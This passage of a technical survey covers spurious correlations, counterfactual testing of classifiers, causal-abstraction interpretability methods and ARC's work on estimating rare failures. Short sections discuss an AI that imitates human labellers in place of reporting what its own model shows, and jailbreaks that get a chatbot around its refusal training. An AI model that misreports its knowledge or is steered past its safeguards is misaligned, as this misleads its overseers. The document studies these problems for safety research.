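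These results are better evidence about the tasks than about which method best resists spurious correlations. DPO and KTO were already ahead in mathematics at 10%, so their lead may have little to do with irrelevant words. Every training set contained spurious examples, so there was no clean baseline. A model that learns to reply "no answer" has mainly learned from a narrow set of examples, which is a different problem from relying on a misleading feature.

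### Whether scale removes the problem

Some AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that larger networks and datasets would not be enough. In their example, people are more likely to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, but the model cannot observe the weather. Suppose people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days, and buy ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days. In a town where 80% of days are sunny, someone in shorts buys ice cream 57% of the time. In a town where 20% of days are sunny, the figure is 35%. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from both towns learns 50%, which is wrong for both. As with ColoredMNIST, more data in the same proportions would not help.

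Telling the model which town each person lives in would correct its predictions, but the model could still be *causally confused*, meaning wrong about what causes what. If it suggested handing out shorts to sell more ice cream, the plan would fail, because shorts do not affect appetite for ice cream. The argument is that language models learn from a fixed body of text full of such correlations, and people then use the models to make decisions that can create situations the text did not cover.

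The proponents considered several objections:

- A correct causal model may be the simplest explanation of enough data, so a large network might find it anyway. They called this plausible but speculative.
- The training data may be so broad that little is truly new to the model. They doubted this, especially for tasks that people cannot do themselves.
- Continued training could correct mistakes as they appear. They replied that this might be too slow if the model's own actions changed the situation suddenly.

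Critics added that a network can infer hidden variables from other clues, and that models learn about causation from books, as people learn much of their science. A larger model could, for instance, infer the weather when people in shorts also mention sunscreen. The calculation above holds only while the weather stays hidden, so scale can help by improving the model's use of such clues.

Pretraining on more data has clearly reduced some failures. On PACS, ERM scored 62% with the frozen network in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, 84% in the experiments with Fishr and SAGM, and 94% with the CLIP features that Bai and colleagues used. The set-ups differ in other ways, but these gaps are far larger than those between ERM and IRM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the standard benchmarks are no longer hard enough for models like CLIP, possibly because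 CLIP's training data included similar images, which would mean that sketches and cartoons are not a new distribution for it.

Better features do not help when the spurious feature carries information that the core feature lacks. On ColoredMNIST, for example, ERM scored only 9% even with CLIP features. Even language models with billions of parameters follow misleading suggestions in a prompt, as the consistency training experiments showed.

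High average accuracy can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of test examples on which better accuracy on familiar data no longer predicts better accuracy on new data. Some groups could have turned up by chance, but that is less likely because the examples in each group had a recognisable meaning in common. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

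None of this isolates the effect of model size. Shuieh and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama and thought the larger models might be more robust, but called the evidence inconclusive.

According to the 2022 argument, the most important open question was whether fine-tuning can correct what a model learned in pretraining. Last-layer retraining gives some grounds for optimism, since it works when the network has already learned the core feature but relies on it too little. But it requires balanced data, so someone must already know which correlation to break. It also corrects predictions, whereas the ice-cream example concerns the effects of actions. Reinforcement learning can supply some evidence about those effects, because the model acts and receives feedback on the result. A model that had tried handing out shorts could learn that doing so does not increase ice cream sales, though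 this would not necessarily correct its beliefs about actions it had never tried.

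## Testing a trained model with counterfactual inputs

Accuracy on a new distribution measures how often a network is right, but not which features it uses. A more direct test is to give the trained network both members of a counterfactual pair and compare its outputs. This can also expose failures that a check for statistical independence misses.

If the prediction differs between the two inputs in even one correctly made pair, the network is not counterfactually invariant. A large sample of pairs shows how often predictions change, or by how much on average. Neither result shows how the network computes its answer or whether it should ignore the feature.

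### From a suspicion to an edited sentence

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole test for text classifiers, including the search for suspect features. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. To find these features, the language model GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that can be run on every example, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the second sentence. The pipeline drops duplicates and faulty code, then keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, these checks and a final ranking reduced 625 proposals to 10.

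A correlation in the data does not mean that a network uses it. The second step therefore tests the network on examples where pattern and label disagree, such as pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. If the network predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for pairs without a negation word, the pattern stays on the list. All ten patterns passed for both networks. This test still shows only a correlation, because sentences with negation words may also differ from others in ways that mislead the network.

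In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the rewritten examples without seeing the original labels. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the network's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine patterns met this standard on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

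| Pattern and associated label | Rewritten pairs | Average drop, BERT | Exploited by BERT | Exploited by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (follows) | 106 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long (neither) | 93 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in second sentence (contradicts) | 421 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" (contradicts) | 78 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
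| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" (contradicts) | 27 | 7.4 points | No | No |

Of the ten patterns, the last had the strongest association with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a network does not necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. But BERT's average drop for this pattern was almost as large as for negation words. They calculate that, with only 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

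The positive results have a different weakness, because some of the rewrites may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten MNLI pairs and found that the label had arguably shifted in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of all the rewritten pairs have a new label, even a perfect classifier would lower its average probability for the old label by about 10 points, which is within the range of drops measured on BERT (about 7 to 15 points).

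HANS is a test set built to catch classifiers that rely on words shared between two sentences. When the second sentence reused words from the first but did not follow from it, BERT was right only 1% to 10% of the time, depending on the type of pair, and RoBERTa 30% to 81%. This suggests that BERT relies on shared words much more than RoBERTa does. But removing the shared words had a similarly clear statistical effect on both networks, so part of that effect may come from the rewriting itself. Rewriting the sentences while keeping the shared words would be a useful control.

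For film reviews, the suspected patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and none of the 13 with enough examples to test counted as exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome, because these words express what the task is meant to measure. But removing "excellent" from a favourable review may have little effect because the rest of the review is favourable too. A removal test can likewise miss a spurious feature if a second one is enough to produce the same prediction.

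By default, UNMASK removes all the listed patterns in an example together, which helps with this problem but makes it harder to tell which pattern mattered. On a dataset of toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but interjections failed on BERT when removed alone. The ten included mentions of religion and race, but also insults such as "idiot", which most people would consider relevant to toxicity.

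The list was still useful for repairing the model. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced by nine of these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

### Altered faces, birds and X-rays

No line of code can check a photograph for a smile, so Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other classifiers for this. They start with one classifier, say for pointy noses, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They shift these numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's output fastest, usually until it has fallen by 0.6. They then give the images from before and after the shift, x and x′, to a second classifier and calculate the *relative change*:

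$$\frac{f_{\text{second}}(x')-f_{\text{second}}(x)}{f_{\text{first}}(x')-f_{\text{first}}(x)}$$

A value of 1 means that the edit moved both outputs equally, and 0 means that the second classifier did not respond.

In the training labels for photographs of celebrities, pointy noses and smiles were only weakly correlated, but edits that removed a pointy nose also lowered the smile classifier's output. Big noses and being male were strongly correlated in the labels, yet edits aimed at one hardly affected the classifier for the other. To check the method, Cohen and colleagues gave a smile classifier a known flaw by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier. On an example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

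On Waterbirds, the second classifier recognised water backgrounds. The relative change was 0.35 for a baseline network, 0.25 for one trained with GroupDRO, and 0.42 for one trained with Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. By this measure, Just Train Twice increased reliance on the background, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction for all the robust training methods. The Just Train Twice network was also worse than the baseline at recognising waterbirds.

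The result also depends on the second classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that a cow classifier and a chicken classifier would seem to share features if both responded to beaches. They trained their background classifiers on Waterbirds images, where bird and background usually match, so these classifiers may respond partly to the bird. This could explain some of the 0.25 that remained after GroupDRO.

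In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) vary the patient's sex and age in chest X-rays to test their classifier, which looks for fluid around the lungs. A generator produces 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, while keeping disease status fixed. They record how often the classifier's decision changes and measure the accuracy of its average prediction over the 16 versions.

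They tested these measures on classifiers with known biases. For some, they left most of the men with the disease and most of the healthy women out of the training data. As the bias increased over nine steps, ordinary test loss rose in 6.3 of them on average, and the counterfactual versions of the loss rose in 7.3 to 8.7. Measuring how often a classifier's decisions change requires no disease labels, so a hospital could do it before anyone has diagnosed the patients.

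The absolute figures are harder to interpret. On X-rays from a second dataset, the classifier without deliberate bias changed its decision for 14.3% of the altered images, compared with 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. Most of the changes therefore had some cause other than the added bias. The classifier without deliberate bias may still rely on age and sex, or the generator may be altering signs of disease, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend validating the generator and also testing on real data from elsewhere.

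### When the counterfactual is a guess

Nobody has an X-ray of the same patient with the opposite sex, so ordinary data cannot show whether a generated one is correct. As with the two coins, generators that fit the available data equally well can give different answers for an individual case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends giving bounds on the answer, or showing how it depends on the assumed causal structure, when nobody can verify the assumptions.

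A generator may also change more than the tester wanted. In celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being female, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* shows that some generators change hair colour and gender together. If a classifier relied only on gender, a test with such images would wrongly suggest that it relied on hair colour.

Language models make similar mistakes when they rewrite text. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, shows this by rewriting text twice. When a language model turned negative reviews into positive ones and then back again, the reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment, such as grammar or tone. *RATE* therefore compares two rewritten texts instead of a rewrite with an original, so that both contain the language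 model's unintended changes.

### What a clean sample shows

Even with perfect pairs, a test covers only the features that someone has named or a program has proposed. UNMASK covers only patterns that fit into a line of code, which leaves out topic and writing style. Cohen and colleagues' method requires a second classifier for each feature.

For the features it does cover, a test can only bound the failure rate. Suppose a model gives the same answer to both versions in all n independent pairs. If it fails at a true rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

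$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 300, the bound is about 1% (0.99%). A model that fails in 1% of cases would still pass about 5% of the time, and would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean pairs.

The failures could also be concentrated in one group. A classifier that failed on every image from a group making up 1% of the data would have the same 5% chance of passing, because a random sample of 300 images might include none from that group. Sampling each group separately avoids this problem.

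The calculation assumes independent pairs, so ten edits of each of 30 sentences do not count as 300 independent pairs. It also covers only one feature. With 300 clean pairs for each of ten features, each bound must rise to about 1.75% for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the kind of change tested. A clean result with cues placed before the question would give no bound for cues at the end of the prompt, where consistency training often had little effect.

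### Whether robustness proves causal knowledge

If a model did well under every possible change, not just a sampled kind, one might conclude that it understood what causes what. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem of this sort. The environment is a causal graph of variables, some of which the agent may not observe. The agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and its utility depends on that decision and the environment. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what they changed. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best decision rule for the changed environment.

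The interventions are *local*, meaning that each changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as reversing it or setting it to a constant. The experimenter can also mix interventions by choosing one at random with known probabilities. If an agent has low regret under all such mixtures, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment.

The proof uses the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent sees neither but scores a point for guessing Y correctly. We want to find p, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. We tell the agent that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. Y is then 1 with probability qp, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half. If the agent's guess switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

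We can then repeat the procedure with X set to 0. If the switch now comes at q = 0.83, Y is 1 with probability 0.6, so X affects Y. If Y had caused X instead, setting X would not have changed Y, and both switches would have come at the same q. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch early or late, so our first estimate could fall anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem shows that the graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility can be recovered from an optimal agent in almost all environments. When the agent has small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

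The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility, which is true of an image classifier but not of a robot. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise one fixed rule would always be enough. The most demanding assumption is that regret stays low under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including hidden ones.

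A network trained to ignore a nuisance does not have low regret in this sense. Suppose that in a version of ColoredMNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time, and someone reverses every colour and tells the agent. The best rule is then to predict the opposite of the label that the colour used to match, which is right 90% of the time, while a network that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. The shape network would pass every recolouring test without having learned how colour depends on the label, so counterfactual invariance does not imply causal knowledge.

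Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considered new goals instead of new environments. If an agent achieves goals with many steps almost as reliably as possible, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, suppose an agent's success rate is at least 90% of the best possible on all goals of up to 50 steps. If the true probability of a transition is one half, the agent's choices determine it to within 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a model of these probabilities.

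These transition probabilities generally do not show which of two variables at the same moment causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average and allows the agent to choose at random. Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of what each action would do is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also allows random choices, but the estimate is then less accurate. It adds that if every state looks the same to an agent, the agent's best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities.

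The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the original theorem concerns only behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this does not show that the agent uses one internally. Similarly, one can derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets even if the person has never calculated one. The post also calls it unnatural that the agent learns of each intervention directly, since real agents have to detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to unannounced changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.

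An ordinary test suite does not meet the theorem's premise. With ten binary variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, reverse it, or fix it at 0 or 1, which gives over a million combinations before any random mixing. A suite that tested the agent above only at q = 0.6 and q = 0.7 would show little about p. The agent could answer correctly by knowing only that p lies between 0.71 and 0.83, or by memorising the two answers.

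Smaller sets of tests can still be informative. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require some causal knowledge, and the proof about goals uses only a small set of well-chosen goals. But that proof assumes a known, finite set of states, and nobody has a complete list of the variables behind a photograph or a conversation. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

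## Testing the mechanism inside a trained network

The tests described so far change a network's input and compare its outputs. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a trained network, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. The field of *mechanistic interpretability* uses this access to work out which algorithm a network runs.

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a network implements a proposed algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a causal model with a few variables and the network as a causal model with very many. The network implements the algorithm if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part has the same effect on the network's output as changing the variable has on the algorithm's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the theory as a common framework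 for interpretability methods.

### One interchange intervention

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is the value of (w = x) = (y = z), which is "true" if both pairs match or neither pair does. A natural algorithm first computes B₁ := (w = x) and B₂ := (y = z), then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. If each object is 0 or 1, its first layer computes

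$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(w-x),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-w),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-z),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(z-y)$$

where ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. The later layers compute ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and an output of 0 means "true".

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together encode B₁, while h₃ and h₄ together encode B₂. An *interchange intervention* tests this by running the network on a base input but replacing part of its internal state with the values produced by a source input.

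| Run | w, x, y, z | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (false) |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (false) |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (true) |

The swap should change B₁ to false. B₂ is already false in the base input, so the algorithm predicts "true". The network also outputs "true", although it outputs "false" for both original inputs. This result refutes a rival hypothesis that h₁ and h₂ carry only the value of w. That hypothesis predicts no change, because w is 1 in both inputs.

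*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Patching the cue-carrying heads after consistency training was also an interchange intervention, with the plain prompt as the source.

### Learning which directions to swap

A trained network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that should answer "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit depends on both inputs. The network answers "true" if the two units' values add up to more than 1.8.

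The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Giving the base input the source's value of p should produce "true". But swapping in the source's first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true".

*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation R by gradient descent. With D as a matrix that selects the coordinates to swap, the new internal state is

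$$\hat{h}=R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Training adjusts R until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this method to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. In the first layer, the best rotation reached 100% accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object scored about 50%, no better than chance. However, these scores come from the swaps used to learn the rotation, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on new swaps.

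A network can also get a perfect score without storing the proposed variable. In another experiment, BERT had to judge whether a sentence still follows when one word changes, for instance from "taxi" to "car". The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, and when it was swapped, BERT's outputs matched the algorithm's predictions every time. But a second rotation split this variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored the words and not the relation between them. The same check failed to split the equality variable in the three-layer network, which supports the original interpretation of that network.

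### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Using a rotation assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions, and there is growing evidence that networks store some variables in other ways. Curved maps would avoid this assumption, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer distinguishes all inputs and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order.

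The theorem holds because such a map can work like a lookup table. Each internal state identifies its input, so the map can write the algorithm's variables for that input into separate coordinates. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no real input has. The inverse map can send this combination to any internal state that gives the required output, so the map can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

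In practice, too, flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy on hierarchical equality, even for networks with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models, and also found alignments for small trained models that cannot do the task. The one exception was on hierarchical equality, where even flexible maps scored about 50% for the algorithm that stores only the first object. The researchers attribute this to maps that were still not flexible enough.

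Philosophers met a similar problem when they first defined what it means for a physical system to run a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that early definitions required only some mapping between the system's states and the program's, and that "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too lenient. Geiger and his colleagues defend causal abstraction but accept that looser mappings may lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They argue for judging these questions by generalisation and prediction.

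In the language-model experiments, the flexible map failed on test sentences with names absent from training, as a lookup table would. The problem had not appeared on new sentences with familiar names. A test of generalisation therefore needs held-out inputs that differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the hypothesis.

Another defence is to allow only linear maps. During training, their accuracy on the names task rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, whereas a sufficiently flexible map was almost perfect throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses the narrower question of which changes of representation preserve an abstraction, and takes the abstraction itself as given.

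Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose a coordinate n controls the verb, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Another coordinate g records the subject's gender, but nothing later in the network uses it. "The man" might have the state (g, n) = (−2, −1) and "the woman" (2, −1).

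Suppose we now copy only the component along the diagonal, g + n, from "the woman" into "the man". Then g + n changes from −3 to 1 while g − n stays at −1, so the new state is (0, 1). The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if gender controlled it.

Swapping the states of two women easily refutes this absurd hypothesis, because the verb stays "is" while the hypothesis predicts "are". A wrong hypothesis that also predicted the model's ordinary answers would pass that check. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such *parasite features* in pretrained language models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

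### Several explanations of one network

Even without a learned map, several explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" for two inputs. An algorithm for this could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for each input whether it is the only true one.

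Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, and each achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in several places. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute the answer alone. They found many, and the neurons in a single part could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

Arguably, an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This seems reasonable for "exclusive or", where both algorithms give the same answer to all four possible inputs. It is less reassuring for an image classifier, because an explanation based on the bird and one based on the background could both pass the tests on the available images but predict different outputs for a bird in a new place. Méloux and colleagues suggest using stricter criteria when a unique explanation is needed, or checking each explanation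 against several complementary criteria.

### States the network never visits

Swaps can also put a network into states that no input produces. Suppose the states produced by inputs of one class fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates in every possible way produces such *divergent* states unless the original states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measure divergence in three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

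Divergence can be harmless, depending on the claim being tested. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to the state doesn't change the result. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap may combine values that never occur together without changing the answer. But a change that cancels out in a layer's result can still alter the individual multiplications inside the layer, so it could undermine a claim about those multiplications.

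Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a network whose internal state is four numbers. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Three units take this state as input, and the network outputs "A" if any of them is active. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four natural states.

An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class-B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". But the two units that normally indicate class A are still inactive. The output changed only because the third unit, which no natural input activates, is now at 0.5.

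The altered state can also behave differently from the natural states when the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. A signal of 0.8 changes the altered state's answer to C, while the natural states' answers change only when the signal is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss this difference.

To keep swapped states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent* loss to distributed alignment search. For each swap, they average natural states whose variables have the values that the swapped state should have. Calling this average $h_{CL}$, they add a multiple of

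$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\hat{h}-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},h_{CL})$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small multiple of the loss reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the loss applied only to the causal directions reduced one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues stress that hidden pathways may still be active when divergence is lower, and they have no general way to identify the harmful cases.

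### Matching the claim to the evidence

Many disputes about these methods come from claims that are stronger than the experiments support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the three layers of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around its training.

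| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Activations in this layer predict refusal | Recorded activations and responses | Whether the model uses this information |
| Interventional | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | Experiments on a set of prompts | Whether other parts could do the same, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
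| Counterfactual | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | The same prompt with the change and everything else fixed | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with some activations changed, but claims about a concept such as honesty are harder to test this way, because nobody knows which change to the activations would alter honesty and nothing else.

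They also distinguish sufficient from necessary causes. If patching some components changes the answer, those components are sufficient to change it, at least on average over the tested prompts. But the network may have other routes to the same answer, so this doesn't show that they are the only mechanism. To test whether the components are necessary, researchers can disrupt them and see whether the behaviour disappears.

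In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That figure depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

One proposal is to use identifiability theorems to work out which internal variables can be recovered from the data. One method compares a network's activations on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It can separate sentiment from topic only if the two don't always change together across the pairs. Similarly, matched pairs of images can remove a network's reliance only on the nuisance features that differ between the paired images.

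### The network's computation and the world's causes

An algorithm can accurately describe a network's computation even when the network relies on a spurious feature. For example, a ColoredMNIST network might rely only on the spurious feature of colour. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, "the digit is red", could then pass every interchange test, because it is exactly what the network computes.

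Whether the network's computation fits the causal structure of the task is a separate question, which requires a causal model of the task to answer. The computation doesn't always need to run in the same direction as the causal process. For example, a film review classifier computes the rating from the words, although the reviewer's rating influences the words, and the classifier can still use only core features. An internal test can add evidence about which features the classifier uses, which someone can then compare with what they know about the task.

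### Ruling out an imitator of human inferences

One proposal from AI alignment theory tries to use the world's causal structure to test a network's answers. Suppose an AI has a detailed internal model of the world and learns to answer questions from examples labelled by people. When someone asks "Is there a dog?", the intended answerer checks the AI's model for a dog, while an imitator predicts what a human labeller would conclude. The two agree whenever the labeller is right, but if a loudspeaker plays recorded barking, the imitator may report a dog even though the AI's model correctly contains none.

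People believe that dogs cause barking, so one might require a network's answers about dogs and barking to be causally related in the same way. The simplest version would intervene on cases where the labeller is mistaken, but anyone who could produce such cases with correct labels could add them to the training data instead.

A subtler version looks at why the answers fit together. Suppose the AI's model contains a chain A → B → C, and people use simpler concepts A′, B′ and C′ for its parts. The intended answerer translates each part separately. We could confirm that its answers about A′ and B′ are related as people expect using only the link from A to B and the two translations, even if we replaced the rest of the computation with nonsense. The imitator first predicts what a person would observe, which depends on the whole chain, then infers A′, B′ and C′ from that observation. Its answers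 have the expected relation only because the entire simulated world produced a realistic observation.

One could also test conditional independence. In the chain, A and C are independent given B, but a person who observed only the sum A + C would form correlated beliefs about them. An imitator would reproduce this correlation. The intended answerer might also fail the test, because B′ simplifies B and may leave out something that links A to C. The relations people believe in may also hold only in familiar situations. The proposal therefore still lacks a criterion that reliably separates the two answerers.

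### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will fail without relying on samples of its behaviour, because rare failures take many samples to observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸ for the catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

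The result depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. ARC conjectures that whenever a simple assumption like this fails, it fails for a structural reason that an explanation could supply to the estimator.

Its *matching sampling principle* makes the goal more precise. For any type of network M with weights θ, there should be an estimator G that uses a short explanation π of the network's structure. Given a context c, it estimates the average output over random inputs x. In about the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, it should achieve

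$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The contexts are included because an explanation of a single average could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose that a structural argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and finds an output of 1 on each. Without further structural evidence, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate 1.

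Unlike causal abstraction, this approach does not need variables that people understand. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it. That avoids having to match internal states to human concepts, but people may not be able to tell from the explanation whether the network relies on the bird or the background.

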